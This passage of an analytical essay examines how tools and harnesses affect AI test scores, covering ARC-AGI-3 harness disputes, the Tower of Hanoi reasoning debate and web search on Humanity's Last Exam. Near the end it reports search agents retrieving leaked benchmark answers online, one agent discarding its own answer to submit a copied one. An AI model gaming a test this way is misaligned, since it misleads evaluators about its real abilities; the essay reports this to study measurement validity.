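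Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language, and not just the ability to speak.

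Digital Andy's makers found something similar to the babies' case. Without the database, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. When they told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it correctly identified the man with the notebook, so the information was probably already in its weights. A tester who saw only the first answer might have concluded that the model needed retrieval, although a clearer question was enough.

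Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this mistake auxiliary oversight, which means blaming the model for a failure caused by an obstacle in the test. They discuss an experiment in which people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

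A model can also fail because it does too little processing. In one experiment, a model was given a sentence about making lamps and had to work out whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big. It chose the wrong word after a few steps of internal processing and the right one after more, with the same question and no added tools. A test that stopped the model after those first few steps would have underestimated its ability.

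Tools are harder to classify. In some puzzles, a model must change a string of letters in the same way as an example. Models did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and one group concluded that the models were bad at analogies. Another group replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a Python interpreter. There is a good case for providing the interpreter if the test is supposed to measure analogy, but in a test of counting, the interpreter would do the counting for the model.

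This agrees with the substitution rule, under which a test excludes only aids that would let a system pass without the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, but leave open whether those conditions include a tool. Their example is a student who can't solve a problem in her head but can with pen and paper. She still does every step herself, which she wouldn't if she used a calculator.

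GPT-5's zero for storage is not a case of auxiliary oversight, because a clearer prompt or more time would not have given the bare model anywhere to keep the information. A memory store would give the system an ability the bare model lacks.

### Is "contortion" a biased idea?

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours. They argue that a model can add even if its method is one no person uses, as long as the method works on new sums. A model that had only memorised a list of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the list.

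By this standard, some of Hendrycks and colleagues' complaints about contortions are fair. If a long context stops working after a month, the system doesn't have a general ability to remember, and it isn't chauvinist to say so. But it would be chauvinist to reject a workaround that had proved reliable just because people remember differently. The storage tests come close to doing that, since they exclude a database before anyone has seen how well it works. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept an adapter as memory, and it arguably resembles learning in a brain more than a database does.

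But critics who call the ban chauvinist assume that the database is part of the AI, which is what they need to show. Millière and Rathkopf defend the strategies that a model itself uses. If the database isn't part of the AI, excluding it doesn't dismiss any of the AI's abilities, just as it isn't biased to grade a student without her encyclopedia.

Even if the database is part of the mind, a tester could, without bias, credit it for phone numbers but not for voices or practical skills, where a database is much less general.

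A related mistake is to compare AI with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, many well-educated adults would probably fail the AGI Score's test of remembering a list of words. Before claiming that an AI's memory is worse than a person's, a tester should give the same list to some people.

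### A mind in four parts

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a single member of a species called tines is about as intelligent as a wolf. Four or five of them together exchange thoughts by sound so quickly that the pack becomes one person. A critic of the AGI Score has imagined an AI with the same structure, made of four separable parts that are stupid alone but think like a person together. The critic argues that this AI would fail the test even though it was an AGI.

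That conclusion is hasty. The AGI Score's bans apply to external tools, and its published rules don't limit the number of parts an AI can have, so a grader who treated all four parts as the AI could give it full marks. But another grader could treat one part as the AI and the other three as its tools, and switch those three off. The score reported for the pack would then measure only one wolf's intelligence.

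The example is a good argument against assuming that any part a tester can detach must be external, or that every mind has one central part that does the real thinking. The definition of AGI as matching an educated adult requires neither assumption.

It tells us less about current AI. Suppose an engineer replaces one of the four parts with a database, and the pack can still think and remember as well as before. The parity principle suggests that the database is now part of the mind. But suppose the engineer replaces three parts with a database, a calculator and a search engine, and the remaining part can still hold a conversation when all three are off. This system is much more like a language model with tools, since the model can do a great deal alone. It makes sense to ask what the central part of such a system can do by itself, even if it is also reasonable to grade the complete system.

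### Two tests for Otto

The purpose of a test determines whether Otto should have his notebook, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the notebook is part of his mind. A neurologist who wanted to know how far his disease had progressed would take it away before testing his memory, even if everyone agreed that it was part of his mind. If everyone agreed instead that it was only a tool, a social worker who wanted to know whether Otto could live alone would still let him keep it.

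The same is true of most AI assessments, so the philosophy doesn't settle the scoring question. It matters more when someone claims that an AI itself remembers, rather than that a product can recall a customer's address. The claim about the AI depends on where the boundary between it and its tools lies, and philosophers have defended several answers.

The arguments rule out some reasons for choosing a boundary. Being outside the weights isn't enough reason to exclude a database, because whether the boundary belongs at the weights is the question in dispute. Nor is the system's failure without the database enough reason to include it, since the system would also fail without electricity. A better reason to exclude the database is that it is slow and unreliable, or that the system seldom consults it. A better reason to include it is that the system uses it as readily as Otto uses his notebook.

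## How much of a score belongs to the harness

A harness can change a score substantially without adding any tools. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. The model couldn't search the web or run code in either test. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work the model could still use.

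### Games without instructions

Both scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games that the foundation designed to be new to every player. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no words or numbers and require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and fall.

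*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. The player has to discover the ghost, notice that it can hold a switch open, and plan later moves around it. Harder levels need several ghosts at once.

The score measures how efficiently the AI learns each game, compared with people who are also playing it for the first time. If a person needs h actions to finish level l and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

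S_l = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The human figure is the upper median of the people who finished the level, so it represents a fairly efficient player. If a game has n levels and the AI completes k of them, its score for the game is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, Σ l S_l) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

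Later levels count for more, and quick play on the early ones can't make up for leaving the later ones unfinished. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves, or run a program if it has one, without losing points.

ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

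The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through their companies' servers, and it keeps another 55 fully private for a prize competition. A harness builder can study the public games but not the others, so the choice of set mattered a great deal in the dispute that followed.

### ARC Prize's case for a minimal harness

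When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize had given the models no tools and had used the same short prompt to tell each one that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would be carried over to the next turn.

ARC Prize wanted to keep harness builders' knowledge out of its scores. Someone who has played the public games could build the solutions into a harness. To show how far this could go, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human players' moves and scores 100% on the public set. A builder could also add general advice about this kind of game, which would raise the score without making the model better at anything else. ARC Prize argued that a future AGI won't need such help, and it set up a separate community leaderboard for people who want to use it.

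Researchers built harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on another game, bp35, with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains from harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

The example doesn't support that conclusion very well. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to one new game, tr87. The Duke team then developed its approach into the PRO-LONG harness, and Claude Fable 5 later used it to score 97.4% on the public set, counting the better of up to two attempts at each game. A zero on any of the 25 games would have limited the total to 96%, so Fable 5 must have scored above zero on bp35. Fable 5 is a stronger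 model, and the games had been public for months by then, but the earlier zero may have had more to do with Opus 4.6 than with harnesses in general.

### OpenAI's two settings

Scores rose quickly over the summer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model on July 24, then a record, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because it could finish much longer commercial games. They read its attempts and found that it thought for a long time before every move, as if it had never seen the game.

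The official harness kept Sol's recent moves and brief notes but discarded the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. On July 29, it reported that Sol's score had risen from 13.3% to 38.3% and that its output tokens had fallen to about a sixth of the earlier number. Sol produced less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

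OpenAI was testing its own model, and it switched on both settings together, so the scores can't be used to separate their effects. But both runs used the same model and games, so the result is good evidence that the official harness had lowered Sol's score.

The result is weaker evidence about which model was ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the semi-private set (7.8%), so its score with the new settings might also have been lower on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's documents disagree about which set is harder. Its paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while its testing policy of November 2026 calls the public set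 harder than the semi-private one.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder reports that he would still exclude harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

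### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies this distinction to a new model. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

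| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The results support OpenAI's July finding. ARC Prize ran these tests with a different model, on games that outsiders can't study. Across the public and semi-private games that the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster, so the harness didn't raise the score simply by using more computing.

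ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, a larger difference that ARC Prize doesn't explain. The harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning, and the model may do more of its thinking in those replies when reasoning is off.

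The foundation keeps the Standard harness because it gives everyone the same simple interface, which makes companies easier to compare. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI prefers its own settings because it trains and sells its models with them, and a test without them measures a situation its customers rarely meet.

OpenAI has the better argument about how to judge whether a model can learn a new game. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI the same test as far as possible, and the people in its testing centre could remember their plans from one move to the next. Retained reasoning also passes the substitution rule, since remembering a theory about a game doesn't replace the ability to come up with one. But the Provider Adapter is harder for outsiders to inspect, because the company doesn't show the reasoning it preserves.

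The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, though even a shared interface suits some models more than others. Models that write good notes to themselves do better with it. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. The wording of the prompt may also matter. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records an earlier revision that explicitly invited models to carry information forward.

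ARC Prize decided to publish both results from then on, with a label for the harness. That policy was still in force in November 2026. Tools remain off by default, and the foundation promises to declare any exception. The policy also limits a run to $10,000, although every run in the Astra table cost more.

Harness labels help only if people repeat them when they quote a score. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW reports that the press, including TNW itself, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. A table in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) credits the older GPT-5.5 with 99.99% on the public set through a provider adapter. OpenAI published that figure for Astra, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% in the official harness, so the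 table probably names the wrong model.

### Why the model has no fixed share

Astra's score can't be divided into 62.7 points for the model and the rest for the harness, as the four corners of ARC Prize's table show.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Max reasoning | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Gain from reasoning | 27.5 | 1.9 | |

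The score rises by 63.4 points from the worst combination of harness and reasoning level to the best. If we change the harness first, that adds 61.5 points, and turning up the reasoning then adds 1.9. If we turn up the reasoning first, that adds 27.5 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. The harness therefore accounts for 97% or 57% of the improvement, depending on the order of the changes.

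Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Its size is the difference between the two harness gains, 61.5 − 35.9 = 25.6 points. The two reasoning gains differ by the same amount. If the interaction were zero, each factor would contribute the same gain in either order, and we could add up the contributions.

A tester could average the results from the two orders, which game theory calls the Shapley value. This credits the harness with 48.7 points and reasoning with 14.7, which add up to the full 63.4. But the average is only a convention for dividing the credit, and changing the harness did not raise the model's score by 48.7 points in any run.

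Part of this interaction arises because scores can't exceed 100%. Astra already had 96.7% in the Provider Adapter without reasoning, so reasoning could add at most 3.3 points. If we instead divide the points a run earned by the points it missed, reasoning triples this ratio in the Standard harness, from 0.54 to 1.68, and multiplies it by 2.4 in the Provider Adapter, from 29 to 70. The interaction almost disappears. But near 100%, small differences in score change the ratio a lot. If the Provider Adapter run with reasoning had scored 99.9% instead of 98.6%, reasoning would have multiplied the ratio by 34.

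Even fully explaining these four numbers wouldn't show how much of the score belongs to the model, because the model is the same in all of them. Without a model, the score would be zero in either harness, which would seem to give the model credit for everything. We can't test the model without a harness, because it needs some software to show it the board. The score depends on both together, so it can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

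The useful questions are about how scores change. When ARC Prize kept the Standard harness and replaced Sol with Astra, the semi-private score rose by 54.9 points. We can't assume that a new model would add as many points in the Provider Adapter, and we can't use OpenAI's July result for Sol to check, because it covers only the public games.

### Whose knowledge solved the game

Credit can also depend on where knowledge came from. Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge and experience. If two players become equally good at chess, one after a week and the other after ten years, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A player who begins with a book of winning moves gets less credit for winning.

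ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions the AI takes to learn a game, but it doesn't count what the system knew beforehand. Suppose a harness builder spends an afternoon exploring the ghost game, then adds a line to the prompt about using ghosts to hold switches open. The model might finish each level in very few actions and get an excellent score, but the action count wouldn't include the builder's exploration. By Chollet's definition, the extra points are due to the builder.

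The knowledge can also come from another model. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi's company makes the software, and the result covers only the public set. Even if the score is accurate, it reflects GPT-5.6's exploration as well as Gemini's ability to follow a manual.

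This is a strong reason to exclude harnesses that contain solutions or strategies, but it doesn't show that assessments should test the bare model, because a developer can put the same knowledge into the weights. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with earlier versions of its benchmark. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, even though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles also keeps that advantage when its tools are turned off, so secret games that differ from the public ones are a better protection.

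The border between harness and model also changes over time. ARC Prize notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around a model, and companies later built it into their products. It expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to follow. The same idea would then start to count on the official leaderboard because a company had adopted it. Chollet's July distinction avoids this problem better than a rule based on the software's location, because it depends on whether the software contains knowledge of the test.

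### General memory, built-in strategies and self-made tools

Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with a simpler version of itself, which helps to separate the contributions of a harness. Their baseline is a coding agent that can read and write files, search them and run Python programs. PRO-LONG adds only a log, in which the harness records every board, action and result. The model can search this log with code instead of trying to keep the whole game in its context. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, the baseline scored 24.0% on the public set, and the agent with the log scored 41.2%.

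The log contains no advice about any game, so it counts as general context management, like retained reasoning and compaction. The log and the tools are also another example of an interaction. The model scored 23.1% when it had the log but could only read files, and 24.0% when it had all the tools but no log. It scored far higher with both, since a model that can't search a record of thousands of moves can make little use of it.

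Other builders supply a strategy. The WorldModeler harness has helper scripts, two assistant agents and a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write a simulator of each game and keep improving it. In a single run with GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1%, only 3.9 points more than PRO-LONG, and used almost six times as many tokens. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't ask for a simulator, but the model often wrote one anyway. The model may therefore have been able to work out much of WorldModeler's strategy for itself.

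A builder's tools can even hurt a model's performance. Tufa Labs, the winning team at the first milestone of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, found that its small open model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised its own code (ARC Prize, 2026).

Some help is difficult to classify. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the board was a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. It needed 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write search programs, compared with about 10 for a person. Each figure comes from one trial, and other models have done very well with text grids, so these results may not generalize.

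Banwait later built software that finds the objects and boundaries in each frame and describes them to the model. This software is task-specific because it had to be designed for grids like these. But the benchmark is designed for players who can already see objects, and people don't have to learn this from the game. A tester could reasonably allow the software when measuring reasoning alone, but should leave it out when testing whether the AI can cope with an unfamiliar screen.

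Models also write some tools themselves, rather than getting them from the harness. In one of the public games, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that modelled how the blocks moved, extended it when later levels introduced switches, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 actions. It got full marks in all five attempts, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it tried Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

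By Chollet's definition, the model deserves the credit for these programs. Fox and colleagues started every game in an empty workspace, so the model must have used only solvers it wrote during that game, from its own experience of the rules. That is very different from receiving a maze solver from an engineer who already knew there would be mazes.

The interpreter still contributes to the result, because it can check thousands of routes without a mistake, which neither the model nor a person could do unaided. ARC Prize therefore treats scores from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no interpreter or scratch pad. It might be fair to say that Astra worked out the rules and chose the method, and the complete system found the route.

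### Near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 5

Two companies report almost perfect scores for Claude Opus 5 in their own harnesses and compare them with its official score of about 30%.

| Reported by | Score | Games | Main differences in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | 30.16% | Semi-private | Official harness, no tools, high reasoning effort |
| NVIDIA | 100% | Public | Coding agent with lasting memory and a supervisor |
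| Strands Agents | 99.95% | 25 games, the size of the public set | File tools, shell commands and a game log |

NVIDIA used AVO, an agent it first built to speed up software for its chips. AVO keeps a memory of earlier results, and a supervisor program redirects the agent when it gets stuck. It completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA connected it to the games through an interface that drew on an earlier ARC-AGI-3 harness. NVIDIA reports that the model received the available actions but no description of the rules or goals. If so, AVO is closer to general agent software than to a set of solutions, although it was adapted to the benchmark.

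NVIDIA is inconsistent about what this proves. In its introduction, it describes the complete system as raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Later, it warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the rest of the test also differed. It also says it has no result on the semi-private or fully private games. The warning is right, because the official scorecard NVIDIA used only confirms the score for a series of moves, and ARC Prize's replay of human moves would also get 100% on these games.

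Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* attributes its result to "the same minimal harness" that developers use in their products. But the published code also builds on PRO-LONG, saves each board to a log, and has the model write its next moves to a special file for the game runner. The excerpt calls functions that assemble the prompts but doesn't show the prompts, so a reader of the post can't tell whether they include advice about the games. Strands doesn't say that ARC Prize checked the result. Still, the model wrote 734 scripts during the 25 games, which suggests that it built many of its own tools.

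Neither result shows that a harness adds 70 points to Opus 5. Measuring that effect would require using the same games and reasoning effort and changing only the harness, as in Fox and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, adding the log to a coding agent raised scores by between 15.7 and 21.0 points across three models. This range reflects only the log's effect, because the baseline agent already had code and files.

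We also don't know how Opus 5 would do in these harnesses on games that their builders couldn't see. Banwait's system, which runs a much smaller model on one graphics processor, scored 63.5% in a public run and 16.53 on the hidden competition set. Some of that drop may be due to the nine-hour limit for the whole hidden set, or to differences in how he calculated the two scores. Astra's results are more encouraging for general software, since it scored almost 100% on the semi-private games with only its usual context management.

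ARC Prize could settle the matter by running the systems on its semi-private games. It doesn't verify outside results by default, but it sometimes does so for exceptional open-source systems. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts the semi-private score if it is within 15 points of the public one. Strands has published its code, so its claim is the easier of the two to check.

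## What web search and code execution do to a test

ARC Prize's second harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score without giving it any tools. Web search and code execution can change a test more directly, because they can supply the fact or calculation being tested. Whether this spoils the test is a question of construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability, or construct, it is supposed to measure.

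A test score can lack construct validity because it depends on something other than the ability being tested. For example, a good mathematician who has just started learning English may get low marks on a mathematics exam written in difficult English. A test can also cover too little of that ability, like a mathematics exam that consists entirely of long division. A rule about tools can create or fix either problem.

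### Calculators and large print

Suppose an exam asks how many 48-seat coaches a school needs for 1,128 pupils. A calculator gives 23.5, but the student still has to recognise that they need to divide, and that the school can't hire half a coach. If the exam measures problem-solving, the calculator is harmless and may even make the scores more accurate, since a student who understands the problem won't lose marks for an arithmetic slip. But if the exam measures long division, the calculator does the whole task.

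Schools make similar decisions about accommodations for students with disabilities. Large print helps a student with poor eyesight read a history exam without giving them any of the answers. Reading the questions aloud to a student with dyslexia is fair in a mathematics exam, but in a reading exam it does the reading for them. Researchers often judge accommodations by the interaction hypothesis, under which a valid accommodation helps the students who need it and makes little difference to everyone else. Extra time tends to fail this test because it also helps many other students, so some researchers require only that the students who need an accommodation benefit more than others.

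These examples suggest that an AI test should allow a tool that removes an obstacle irrelevant to the ability being tested, and exclude one that performs the task being measured. The substitution rule already covers the exclusion, while the allowance explains why a tester might want to provide a tool. A tester can also borrow the idea behind the interaction hypothesis and give the tool to a system known to lack the ability. If that system then passes, the tool is probably performing the task being measured.

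A tester can apply the rule only after saying exactly what the test measures. A dispute about a children's puzzle shows how much this can matter.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

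*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to test models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers gave the models no tools and asked for a complete list of moves, which a simulator checked one by one. They gradually increased the size of each puzzle and gave each model 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers also tested versions of these models that didn't reason first.

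On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning versions, or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. They wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Most surprisingly, they did no better when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

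Defenders of the ban on tools have compared it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Programs that solve the test's puzzles are also well known, so a model could copy one from its training data without understanding the problem.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models understood the puzzle but couldn't write out such long answers. In its preliminary test, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they produced one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so writing it out at ten tokens per move would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit.

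The length limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, though, because the same calculation gives only about 2,550 tokens. The revised version of Apple's paper reports that the first mistake in the eight-disk puzzle came around move 40. It also leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, where length could be a problem, and the largest versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't all cross without a boat for four people, but the researchers had used a boat for three.

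### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |

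A model that is 99% accurate on every move would therefore usually solve the puzzle with five disks and almost never with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake by a small model, Qwen3-4B, which made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and announced after move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle requires 127. The first invalid move might have been bad luck, but a person with real disks would have noticed it.

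A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing it failed after about four moves, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11. The researchers suspect that River Crossing examples are rarer in the training data. They also tried to rule out unlucky random choices by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely next token, but it still collapsed at eight disks. The most likely token can still be wrong, so this removes only the errors caused by random choices.

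The dispute is easier to settle if we separate finding a procedure from carrying it out. Apple's test is a reasonable measure of whether a model can carry out a long procedure without help. The researchers were right to exclude a Python interpreter from that test, because it would make all the moves for the model. But if the test is meant to measure whether a model can find a procedure, writing out 255 moves is an irrelevant obstacle, and the interpreter should be allowed.

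The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can find a procedure, even when the model has an interpreter, because programming courses often use the puzzle as a beginner's exercise. A correct program may show only that the model remembers it. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when the solution is unknown and the model has to develop it. The solvers that models wrote for unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games are therefore better evidence that they can find a procedure.

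One of Apple's arguments for the ban does not fit the evidence. Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the program even though it failed to list the moves. Many people could likewise write a program to multiply twenty-digit numbers that they couldn't multiply in their heads.

A month after Apple's paper, *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) gave models three kinds of help with the same puzzles. In one condition, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it. In another, the model wrote pseudocode and then worked through it itself. In the third, it could record the positions of the disks in a scratchpad, so that it could write the first 300 moves of a long solution, stop, and continue from there.

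Even a test of carrying out a procedure can allow the scratchpad, because the model still makes every move, but a test of working memory could not. Asking for only part of the solution at a time, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, removes much the same obstacle as the scratchpad does.

Song and colleagues report that, with tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. The reasoning models solved some puzzles they had previously failed to solve in River Crossing and in Blocks World, where a player rearranges stacks of blocks. But both kinds of model still failed on some problems. An interpreter doesn't correct a wrong program, so these failures are stronger evidence than Apple's results that the models are weak at finding procedures.

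All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't assume that current models collapse at the same point. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, without an interpreter, suggests that a newer model can work out an unfamiliar game and then play it over many moves. But in those games the player sees the new board after every move, while the models Apple tested had to keep track of the disks themselves, so we can't infer from Astra's score how many disks it could manage unaided.

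A code interpreter can also change how a model reasons. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that access to one raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning shallower. The reasoning also became less coherent as models called the interpreter more often. Marking only the answers would show an improvement, but a tester who wants a sound proof might prefer the model without the interpreter.

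### Web search and Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote in more than a hundred fields. Developers often report scores on it both with and without tools. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it. It also gives a score of 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents at once. Comparing that score with 25.4% would mix the effect of searching with the effect of adding agents.

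HLE is hard to classify under the rule because its questions require both specialist knowledge and reasoning. For example, a question might ask how a rare mineral would scatter X-rays. Looking up the mineral's crystal structure removes an irrelevant obstacle if the test measures reasoning, but it supplies part of what the model should have known if the test measures knowledge. One score can't serve both purposes, so it makes sense to publish scores with and without tools.

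Neither purpose justifies letting the model look up the question itself and copy the answer.

### When the answers are online

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved copies of HLE, complete with answers, from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in a copy of the test and submitted that instead. The researchers call this search-time contamination. It differs from ordinary contamination, where the answers were already in the model's training data.

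The agents found copies of about 3.4% of the HLE questions on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall score, which still matters when leading models are a point or two apart. The leak affected agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic less, because they almost never opened Hugging Face links at the time. But the experiment could underestimate the effect of leaked answers, because they may also have been on other websites that the researchers didn't block.

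They also tried limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores on HLE fell but stayed well above the scores without search. This suggests that much of the benefit came from ordinary research, if the date filter worked, but it may not have. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of two other search engines with questions about events that had already happened. Pages that should have been too old to contain the answer revealed it for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, often because someone had updated an old article.

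These leaks made a model look like a much better forecaster. Its Brier score was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 without them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

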